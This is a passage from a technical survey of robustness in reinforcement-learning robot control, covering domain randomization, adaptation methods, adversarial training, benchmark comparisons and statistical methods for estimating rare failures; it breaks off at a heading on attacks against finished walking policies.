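Rajeswaran and colleagues chose an initial distribution of simulator parameters, P, and then updated it with data. They ran the policy in an unfamiliar target environment, gave more weight to the parameter values that best predicted the results, and retrained the policy. After five episodes in the target environment, the hopper could move without falling. However, the target was another simulation, and the approach works poorly if the initial P gives the true parameter values a very low probability.

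Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, took a different approach at OpenAI. Their method, automatic domain randomization, needs no real-world data once it has a starting point. It begins with a single environment that matches measurements of the real hand, and widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. The algorithm picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the upper or lower end of its current range. It draws the other properties at random.
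2. The policy attempts the task, and the algorithm records the number of successes.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the end outwards. If it is below a low threshold, it moves the end inwards.

Between these checks, the policy trains on environments from the current ranges. In simulation, gradually widening the ranges produced good policies much faster than training on wide ranges from the start.

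They first tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. Each policy had 10 trials on the real hand:

| Ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
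| Automatic, much longer training at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, where the test used the manually set ranges, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. Policies with similar simulator scores can evidently differ greatly in robustness.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to manual tuning. In the team's earlier study, a policy with the same manually set ranges averaged 18.8 successes. When they reran that policy after changing the hand and its simulator, it averaged only 4.0. Engineers could presumably have retuned the ranges, but the new method was meant to avoid that work.

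For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software computed the solution and the policy only had to move the cube. The test sequence had 43 steps. The best policy averaged 26.8 steps, completing the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and getting at least halfway in 6. Policies trained for two weeks never got halfway, averaging 1.8 steps with hand-set randomization ranges and 3.8 with automatic ones. Most of the improvement therefore came with months of further training, during which the team also changed the simulator and the network. The training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total.

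Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real robot hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still completed several moves under each condition, but the researchers didn't count successes, so the demonstration doesn't measure how much performance fell. Training had included interference from random neural networks, which may have resembled some of these disturbances.

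### Why memory makes randomization work better

Randomizing the load during training forces a policy without memory to compromise, because it can't detect whether the walker is carrying a backpack. If the walker's knee needs a torque of 0.4 without the backpack and 0.6 with it, and half the training episodes include it, the policy settles on about 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. A wider range of loads makes the compromise worse, whereas a policy with memory can adjust to each load.

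In an early experiment from *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), a robot arm learned to push an object in simulations with randomized physics. Randomization helped a policy without memory, but not enough for it to do the task consistently. A recurrent network, which has memory, learned faster and reached a higher success rate. A policy given a fixed window of past readings did about as well as the recurrent one in simulation but worse on the real arm.

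Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials to test whether their network uses its memory to work out the hidden conditions. The hand took about 5.6 seconds to turn the whole cube the first time, and about 4 seconds after practice. When they erased the network's memory partway through a trial, the next turn took longer, even though the hand and the cube hadn't changed.

Locking a random joint also made failures jump and then gradually decline. A separate small network could predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Mass probably matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

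### Rapid motor adaptation

The robot hand's recurrent policy had to learn on its own what to remember. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) made inferring the conditions an explicit part of training for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) trains the robot in two stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the policy has information that a real robot would lack. An encoder network receives 17 numbers describing the hidden conditions: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the terrain height. It compresses them into eight numbers, z. The policy receives z along with the current readings and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to represent the aspects of the conditions that should change how the robot moves.

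In the second stage, an adaptation network learns to estimate z from the last half second of readings and actions. The correct z is available in simulation, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The robot walks using the network's own estimates during this stage, including the inaccurate early ones. Otherwise the training data would contain only smooth walking, and the network wouldn't learn to recognize stumbling.

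On the real robot, the adaptation network replaces the encoder. It updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, using slightly wider ranges of conditions than in training. For example, loads went up to 7 kilograms instead of 6, and the conditions changed about once a second instead of once every 2.5 seconds.

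| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Estimating the physical values themselves | 56.5% |
| Domain randomization without memory | 62.4% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Policy with the correct z | 76.2% |

The adaptation network closed about 80% of the gap between plain randomization and the policy given the correct z. Estimating the physical values directly did worse than not adapting at all. Half a second of walking may not reveal those values, because different combinations of load and motor strength can produce the same motion. The robot doesn't need to know them if the same response suits all of those combinations.

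Agents trained with plain randomization failed in 37.6% of episodes, while agents that also knew z failed in 23.8%. The difference is a rough estimate of how much missing information contributes to failure. Most failures in this experiment therefore had some other cause, such as rough terrain or conditions outside the training ranges.

With this method, the real robot carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, twice the heaviest load in training. With plastic over its feet, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. When the adaptation network was switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms, but it didn't move forward. Sudden large disturbances, such as a drop while going downstairs, still sometimes made the full system fail.

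### Successors in 2026

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, kept a history-based estimate similar to z and added a calculation from control engineering. A simple model of the robot predicts how each joint should move under the torques it receives. The method attributes any discrepancy to a disturbance torque d and updates its estimate d̂ by the rule

rate of change of d̂ = L(d − d̂)

The disturbance estimate d̂ can be computed from joint speeds and torques, without measuring the actual disturbance d. The controller subtracts d̂ from its torques, which immediately cancels part of the disturbance, and the policy also receives d̂ as an input. Both steps also happen during training, so the policy learns to walk with part of the disturbance already cancelled.

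For a steady disturbance, the error in the estimate d̂ shrinks as e^(−Lt). Han and colleagues set L = 1, so with time in seconds, about 37% of the error remains after one second and 5% after three. That is fast enough for a steady load such as a backpack, but a shove lasting a fifth of a second would end before d̂ reached 20% of the shove's size.

Across eleven simulated conditions, the robot's speed errors were 18.1% lower than with HIMLoco, an earlier history-based method. It also recovered from an 80-newton sideways push in 76% less time than with HIMLoco. Because d̂ responds slowly to sudden forces, the faster recovery may have come from better responses learned by the policy. The real robot carried 11.5 kilograms, nearly its own weight, although it was trained with loads of at most 3 kilograms.

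Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that history-based estimates work poorly under severe disturbances because the network only learns correlations between past motion and hidden conditions. Their two-legged robot instead collects a batch of data under the new conditions. They use the data to update a learned model of the robot's motion, then continue training the policy inside that model. The robot adapted to a load of 80% of its own weight and to an oily floor. This method suits lasting changes, but it can't help if a disturbance knocks the robot over before it has collected any data.

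### Where randomization falls short

Designers often decide what to randomize after watching the real robot fail, so the disturbances they add to training are no longer unexpected. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids to walk, added rougher terrain to training because the robot's ankles were too stiff on first deployment. For another robot, it randomized joint friction because the ankle mechanism tended to stick.

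Randomization can't always make up for a poor simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomized physics alone was not enough. The researchers first had to improve the motor simulation and then randomize only what remained uncertain.

Not randomizing a property during training makes the policy less robust to changes in that property, but may not make it fail. When Rajeswaran and colleagues varied everything except torso mass, the hopper still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when they varied mass too. Policies trained in a single environment became unstable with even slightly different masses.

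Training also rarely covers some combinations of conditions inside the ranges. If the simulator draws three properties independently, the chance that all three fall in their most harmful tenth is one in a thousand. Automatic range expansion doesn't solve this, because it deliberately sets only one property to an extreme at a time.

Random timing can also make dangerous pushes rare. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes a humanoid that receives a random impulse every five seconds in training, whatever it is doing at that moment. Suppose a walker is vulnerable during a tenth of each stride, and only to pushes from an eighth of all directions. Then about 1 random push in 80 is dangerous. A long training run can still include thousands of these, but they have little effect on the average return. Only about 1 in 6,400 pairs of successive pushes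 would consist of two dangerous ones.

### Randomization against a learned attacker

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested whether timing matters. Their adversary can disturb a humanoid's sensors, actions and motors, but it pays a penalty for every step on which it does so. It learned to do nothing while the robot walked on flat ground and to strike as it stepped onto stairs. Random and learned disturbances had the same types and size limits, so the main difference was in how they were chosen. These were the success rates in simulation:

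| Training | Under random disturbances | Under the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Randomization prepared the robot well for random disturbances but not at all for well-timed disturbances of the same size. The 95.7% score is less informative because the policy that achieved it had trained against the same kind of attacker. Cross-tests by Vinitsky and colleagues showed that such a score can badly overstate robustness.

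Trials on a real humanoid are a better test because they did not involve the attacker. Each policy made 20 attempts on each of five terrains. The policy trained with the attacker succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, and the one trained with randomization succeeded in 64. The gap was largest on stairs (85% against 45%) and smallest on grass (95% against 80%), a difference of only three attempts. Adversarial training started from an already trained policy, so additional training may explain part of the overall difference.

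Randomization works better than training against a learned attacker when the disturbance is a fixed property that the designer chose to randomize. In Lee and Lee's single-pendulum experiment, randomizing masses gave the best result of any method in the hardest mass test but the worst under a steady push. Learned attackers seem to work better when timing matters, as when a foot catches on a stair.

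Zhang and colleagues also found that an attacker needs to be selective. An attacker that interfered at every step made the policy so cautious that it performed worse without disturbances than the policy trained with randomization. Raising the attacker's penalty for each attack improved the policy up to a point, but when the penalty was very high, the attacker attacked too rarely for the robot to learn much.

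## Benchmark comparisons: do robust methods beat ordinary ones?

Researchers who propose a robust method usually test it themselves, on disturbances they chose. Benchmark studies are fairer because they run several algorithms under the same disturbances. In these studies, robust methods usually beat ordinary ones, but often by a modest margin, and the ranking changes with the disturbance and the scoring rule.

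### A near tie on the cart-pole

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two adversarial ones, RARL and RAP. RAP, from Vinitsky and colleagues, trains a policy against a population of adversaries. All four algorithms learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. After training, the team disturbed the policy's observations, disturbed the force on the cart (the action) or tapped the top of the pole. Each disturbance came in five patterns: fresh random noise at every step, a constant offset, a brief impulse, and two kinds of repeating wave.

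No method was consistently best. RAP performed best with random noise in the actions, but PPO did best with strong noise in the observations. PPO also kept almost its full return under a constant extra force on the cart of up to 5 newtons. RARL did slightly better than the others under a constant force on the pole. Under the sawtooth wave, RARL and RAP failed more often than PPO and SAC.

All four methods generally withstood action disturbances better than the other two kinds, although a brief false reading did little harm. This is probably because an extra force on the cart acts in the same place as the motor, so the policy can push straight back. It can't directly cancel a tap on the pole. The comparison is rough because newtons of force and radians of sensor error share no common scale.

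The scoring may also hide some differences. Glossop and colleagues divide each episode's reward by the number of steps it lasted, up to 250, so a policy that drops the pole at step 40 isn't penalized for the 210 steps it missed.

PPO and RAP policies trained without added random noise nearly always did best, even in noisy tests. Adding noise to the observations during training cut the return to almost zero. For forces on the pole, training PPO for twice as long didn't help. These results fit the earlier one-variable example, in which independent random gusts didn't change the best policy.

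Further experiments by Glossop and colleagues are much more favourable to robust training. They trained PPO with domain randomization, varying the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass over narrow, medium or wide ranges. This table gives the average error, so lower is better:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Narrow ranges | Medium ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
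| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Length and masses × 8 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.06 | 3.64 |
| Noisy observations and actions | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.58 | 9.99 | 2.35 | 1.51 |

Wide randomization cut the error by 99% when the pole's length and the masses were 1.5 times their usual values, which is within the wide training ranges, so the policy had trained on similar cart-poles. At eight times the usual values, the pole's length and the cart's mass were outside those ranges, and wide randomization cut the error by only about half. The taps are better evidence of robustness to unexpected disturbances, because the error fell by 93% even though training included no taps.

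Domain randomization had no clear advantage over ordinary PPO on a harder task, flying a simulated drone around a circle. Training with domain randomization stalled before the drone could follow the path accurately.

RARL's results depended on the adversary's strength. When the length and masses were 1.5 times their usual values, RARL with a very weak adversary had an error of 17.9, about the same as PPO's 17.6. With an adversary 50 times as strong, RARL's error fell to 5.8, but its error on the undisturbed task was 3.0, compared with 0.2 for PPO. A benchmark that tests each method at only one setting can therefore show either a tie or a clear win, depending on the setting.

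### Sixty tasks, few direct contests

Robust Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, covers a much wider range of conditions. Its tasks come from eleven families, including walking, robot arms and teams of agents. Its three disruptors can operate in four modes: random noise, deliberate attack, changes to the robot's body, and changes to its surroundings. Experimenters can choose whether a disturbance occurs at every step, once per episode or at longer intervals.

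Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on the half-cheetah with random noise in its observations or actions. Returns fell as the noise increased, and fell faster for agents trained without it. Training with noise seems to have helped here, unlike on the cart-pole. One possible reason is that the half-cheetah's episodes don't end when it stumbles, so the agent can keep learning under noise that would quickly topple a pole.

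OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when its torso and foot changed length. Other tests of robust methods used two robot arm tasks, opening a door and lifting an object. Two features varied together in these tasks, such as the object's colour and position, so a policy could learn to rely on a coincidence.

RSC, which alters its training data to break up coincidental correlations, performed more steadily than ATLA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations, and DBC, which tries to ignore irrelevant details. This test suited RSC particularly well, and two of the benchmark's authors had also helped develop RSC.

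These experiments show that both ordinary and robust methods can lose a lot of performance, but they don't show which kind is better, because the two kinds mostly ran on different tasks.

The benchmark also includes an attacker that uses a large language model. The model receives the task description, current state and reward, and outputs a false state for the policy to act on. Against PPO on Ant, its changes did more damage than random noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. However, random noise from this range averages 0.5, so the model could have done more damage just by choosing values near 0.8, without finding the robot's weak points.

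### How the scoring rule changes the winner

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods, both ordinary and robust, on five simulated bodies. They varied three physical properties for each body. For the walker, these were floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass. They trained each method ten times and tested every policy on an evenly spaced grid of values for these properties.

The ordinary method was TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The strongest adversarial method, M2TD3, trains an adversary to choose the physical properties that most reduce the policy's estimated return. For each body, Zouitine and colleagues rescaled the results so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. These are the averages over the five bodies:

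| Method | Worst cell of the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 (ordinary) | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP (adversary's action blended in) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 had the highest worst-case score and domain randomization had the highest average score, which is what each method trains for. RARL beat ordinary TD3 in the worst case but lost to it on average. NR-MDP lost to TD3 on both measures, perhaps because it was trained against altered actions, while the test altered masses and friction.

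The rescaling exaggerates some differences. On the humanoid stand-up task, TD3 and M2TD3 had similar worst-case returns (64,577 and 71,901), with large variation between training runs. Rescaling turns this gap into a full point, so NR-MDP scored −2.22 there. Without that task, NR-MDP's worst-cell average would be about −0.18 instead of −0.58.

An invented example shows how two policies can swap places under other common measures. Suppose a fast walker and a steady walker both face pushes of five strengths:

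| | Fast walker | Steady walker |
|---|---|---|
| Return with no push | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Return at 20 newtons | 4,600 | 2,900 |
| Return at 40 newtons | 3,800 | 2,800 |
| Return at 60 newtons | 1,800 | 2,500 |
| Return at 80 newtons | 800 | 1,900 |
| Mean return | 3,200 | 2,620 |
| Worst cell | 800 | 1,900 |
| CVaR (average of the worst 40%) | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| Area under the curve, divided by its width | 3,275 | 2,663 |
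| The same area measure, divided by the nominal return | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Drop from nominal at 80 newtons | 84% | 37% |

The fast walker scores better on mean return and on the area under the curve of return against push strength, while the steady walker scores better on the other four measures. If the experimenter divides the area by each walker's nominal return, the steady walker scores better on that measure too, because the fast walker's nominal return is higher.

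The worst-cell result depends on the range of disturbances the grid covers. If the strongest push were 40 newtons, the fast walker would also have the higher worst-cell score, by 3,800 to 2,800. The measured score also tends to fall below the true minimum, because it is the lowest of many noisy averages.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme than optimizing for the single worst case. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the fact that CVaR equals the average return under a worst-case reweighting of the possible outcomes. When CVaR covers the worst 40% of outcomes, an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.5. This lets it make bad outcomes more likely without making the single worst one certain.

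A poor policy can score well on relative measures. A walker that earned 1,000 at every push strength by standing braced would have an area ratio of 1 and a drop of 0%. It would score better than both of the other walkers on these measures while hardly doing the task.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on observations, reports a similar result. It measures area ratios for three ordinary algorithms in simulated landing and driving tasks. Under one attack on the lander, SAC's ratio was 0.59 and PPO's was 1.43, which suggests that PPO benefited from the attack. PPO had barely learned to land, with a best training reward of 122.5 compared with 286.0 for SAC, and small perturbations sometimes happened to help it. In the driving task, PPO's ratio was 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, the same score that a policy would get if it ignored its observations.

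Mohan and colleagues also tested defences that filter observations before they reach the policy. Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's ratio under the same landing attack from 0.59 to 0.75. Other defences did more harm than the attacks. For example, a filter that replaces suspicious readings with older ones lowered another algorithm's ratio from 0.79 to −2.02.

### The largest comparison

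*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of whether robust methods beat ordinary ones. Its main comparison covers 6 ordinary and 14 robust algorithms under 220 changed conditions, with five training runs per method. Eight of the algorithms learn online, by interacting with a simulator, and twelve learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. On the scoring scale, 0 roughly represents random behaviour and 100 a strong reference policy.

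Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones under the mildest changes, but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Part of this gap reflects differences between the underlying algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared robust methods with the ordinary algorithms they were built on, where a match was available:

| Robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval |
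|---|---|---|
| Online, disturbed simulator (RARL, domain randomization) | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Online, altered observations or training data (two versions of ATLA, RSC) | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Offline, altered observations (ATLA) | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, learned models that predict future states (three methods) | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
| Offline, altered data (RSC) | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

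The methods that use learned models scored 9.8 points above the average ordinary algorithm, but only 2.5 points above their own base algorithm. Most of their apparent advantage therefore came from starting with a strong base. For online methods, the best available estimate of the gain from robust training is probably about 6 points, at least on simulated tasks like these.

The disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do best. One version of ATLA, designed for false observations, led the online methods on both observation and action disturbances. Domain randomization led on changed dynamics, as expected, but also on delayed actions, even though it was trained without delays. These rankings come mainly from one body, the hopper, so they may not hold elsewhere.

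Chen and colleagues also combined disturbances. In the same hopper test, they changed friction, masses and motor strength, pushed the torso, added noise to the torques and delayed the actions. The strongest online method and the strongest offline method both scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances.

An agent can also score well on a task while behaving unsafely. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, domain randomization matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that also penalizes uncertain safety outcomes. But SPiDR stayed within its limit on joint-position violations in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

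### What can tilt a comparison

Some methods are trained on variations in the same properties that the test changes. In Chen and colleagues' tests of walking and hopping bodies, domain randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training, and the main test changed the same three properties by 10% to 40%. Training and testing matched even more closely in Zouitine and colleagues' comparison, where domain randomization and M2TD3 were both trained on the ranges covered by the test grid. Such tests are useful when a designer knows what will vary, but they provide less evidence about unexpected disturbances.

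Another problem is that Chen and colleagues trained ATLA for about 5 million steps and PPO, its base algorithm, for 2 million. They did this to keep ATLA's official settings, and ATLA's original evaluation had used the same unequal step counts. The version of ATLA that led on observation and action disturbances also had a memory of the last 100 steps, which PPO lacked. Its lead could come from training against an adversary, the memory or the extra steps. Running PPO with the same memory for 5 million steps would help separate these explanations.

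Benchmark results also depend on which saved policy is tested. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to choose: keeping the last policy, keeping the one with the best training score, and testing the candidates separately. The first two became less reliable when performance declined during training, while separate testing stayed accurate. Chen and colleagues normally tested the last policy, which could disadvantage methods with unstable training, but they used the best policy for one offline method, RFQI.

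Benchmark comparisons often use too few independent training runs to distinguish methods with similar scores. Even with ten runs per method, M2TD3's lead over domain randomization in the walker's worst cell (2,214 against 1,318) is only about 1.8 standard errors, but on Ant the gap is more than nine. Mohan and colleagues used three random seeds, but these varied only the test episodes. They tested six trained agents, one per algorithm and task, so their results can't show how much a method varies between training runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports the spread between training runs separately from CVaR, which avoids confusing an unreliable training method with a policy that has occasional bad episodes.

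Most of the head-to-head evidence also comes from simple simulated systems, such as the cart-pole, which has four state variables, and the hopper, which has three motors. Chen and colleagues did test a humanoid with 37 controlled joints, giving every method equal training and the same base algorithm, but they compared only five methods, with three training runs each. The two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions.

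Tests also differ so much between studies that results are hard to combine. Schott and colleagues say that standard frameworks for evaluating robustness are still emerging. Of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only one tested delays, and it included no robust algorithms. Yet delays alone reduced the hopper's score by about two-thirds, even with the strongest methods.

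## Failure searches and the statistics of rare failures

Benchmarks mostly report average scores over a modest number of episodes. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes can easily go unnoticed in such an average, even if it wrecks the robot. To find such failures, or to show that they are rare enough to accept, researchers need either a huge number of tests or a way to target tests at conditions where failure is likely.

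### What a clean record can show

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 15 trials without a failure, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 18%, and after 300 it is 1%. Fifteen such trials are weak evidence that a robot is reliable, because one that fails one time in six would still pass all 15 about 6% of the time.

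Records that include failures are just as imprecise. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from 35% to 93%, and nine in ten with a rate from 55% to nearly 100%. Ten trials each are therefore hardly enough to show that a robot with nine successes is more reliable than one with seven.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that considers one at-fault crash worse than losing 100 million miles of good driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer than one crash per 100 million miles, the company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without causing a crash.

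In simulation, a humanoid trained only to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, but a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

The bounds also apply only to conditions like those in the trials, so three hundred runs without a fall in still air don't bound how often the robot falls in wind.

### Simulating the rare event more often

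Importance sampling makes a dangerous event more common in simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the event's true frequency. Suppose a gust occurs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes and knocks the robot over half the time, and nothing else knocks it over. The true failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 episodes.

Plain simulation finds falls only by chance. The relative error of the estimated fall rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of falls, so a 10% error requires about 100 falls, or about two million runs.

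Now let the simulator produce a gust in half of all runs. Each fall in a gust then gets a weight that makes up for the extra gusts:

weight = true probability ÷ simulated probability = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

Of 300 runs, about 150 contain a gust and about 75 end in a fall. The estimate is 75 × 0.0002 ÷ 300 = 0.00005, which is correct, and its relative error is again about 10%.

To get this estimate right, the experimenter has to know the gust's true probability. If gusts actually occur once in 1,000 episodes, the failure rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. Weather records might supply the probability for wind at a particular site, but nobody knows the probability of an unexpected disturbance. The 300 runs are still useful because they show that a gust knocks the robot over about half the time, but they don't give the overall failure rate.

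The problem doesn't arise when the randomness comes from the agent itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model's own random choices lead to a rare event, including events as rare as one in a billion. Outside disturbances don't come with known probabilities, but a language model computes the probability of each of its choices, so the weights can be calculated.

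If the experimenter overlooks a kind of failure, importance sampling can give an estimate that is right on average but nearly always too low. Suppose that patches of ice also occur once in 10,000 episodes and always make the robot fall, but the experimenter makes only the gusts more frequent. The true failure rate is now 0.00015. In 300 runs, there is about a 98% chance that none of the gust-free runs contains ice, and the estimate then stays near 0.00005. If one does contain ice, that fall gets a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.0067, roughly 45 times the true rate.

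*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, in which standard adaptive sampling tends to miss the third and underestimate the risk. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn that without safeguards the variance of the estimate can be infinite, and that even a finite variance doesn't guarantee stable results from a limited number of runs.

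As one safeguard, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) draws some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from there, no weight can exceed 10. This limits large overestimates, but a small sample can still include no runs with ice.

### Learning where a policy fails

The gust example assumes that the experimenter already knows what to simulate more often. To find this out, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, which were the humanoid's initial pose in one task and the shape of a race track in another.

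The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from versions of them saved earlier in training, which failed more often. To search for a failure, the method draws 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 tracks), runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

To estimate the failure rate, it instead picks starting conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk, and reweights the results. A start with a predicted risk of 25% then comes up 50 times as often as one with a risk of 0.01%, rather than 2,500 times, so starts that look safe still get some tests. If the predictions are correct, this also minimises the variance of the estimate.

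| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% reliability. A simpler search, which replays the starting poses that caused falls in training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. It found no failures for one humanoid, because that agent had learned to handle all the old poses but still fell from new ones.

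Uesato and colleagues also had to choose the most reliable of 50 saved versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing recorded no falls for 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. With guided sampling, they picked a policy that was more than three times as reliable. Later versions weren't always safer than earlier ones, so keeping the last one would have been a poor choice.

The search depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same ways as its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the network has no examples of it. The experiments also drew poses and tracks from fixed distributions of ordinary starting conditions and added no outside disturbance, so the results concern rare failures in normal operation.

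*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to disturbances. A simulated four-legged robot crosses ground where bumps and hollows of up to 10 centimetres can appear as it walks. The original policy failed about once in 2,800 runs, so 120,000 ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures. When a network chose risky ground more often, about the same number of runs produced at least 681 failures.

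He and colleagues then trained a second policy on the risky cases and switched to it when the predicted risk was high. The weighted failure rate fell from 0.036% to 0.015%. But the new system also failed in 335 of the guided runs where the original had succeeded, so repairing known failures can create others.

He et al. used the same approach on a real robot arm that picks up a banana, varying the positions of the objects. The estimated failure rate was 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. He et al. note that their pool of test scenarios may not match real deployment. The same risk network is also used to select the training data, determine when to switch policies and target the tests, so a kind of failure it can't detect would probably be missed in all three.

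### Searching for the most likely failure

Almost any system fails if the disturbance is violent enough, so a search that looks only for failure may return something absurd. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the searcher chooses the disturbances. Its reward has three parts:

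- at each step, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system failed
- at the end, a penalty of −d if it didn't, where d measures how far it was from failing

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability density, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the most probable one scores highest. The searcher uses the distance d to judge which near misses are worth pursuing.

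Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution, independently at each step. A gust of x standard deviations then lowers the score by x²/2 compared with still air. One gust of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8 points, while ten gusts of 1 standard deviation lower it by 5 in total. If both sequences make the robot fall, the searcher ranks the ten small gusts higher because they are e³, or about 20, times as probable.

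Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation with the same computing time found none.

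In some of the three-aircraft failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. For each system, they searched 2,700 encounters for paths on which only that system failed, and kept the ten best paths per encounter. They found 28 such paths for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. This kind of test could show whether a retrained policy has new weaknesses, such as the 335 new failures of the four-legged robot.

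ACAS X is an aircraft collision avoidance system, so these results show how well the search works but provide little evidence about neural controllers such as walking policies. The search also finds examples of failures without estimating how often failures occur. A robot could have one fairly probable way to fail, or thousands of improbable ones that add up to a higher failure rate.

### Attacks on finished walking policies

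A finished policy is easier to attack than one still in training, because it no longer changes and the attacker can specialise in its weaknesses.

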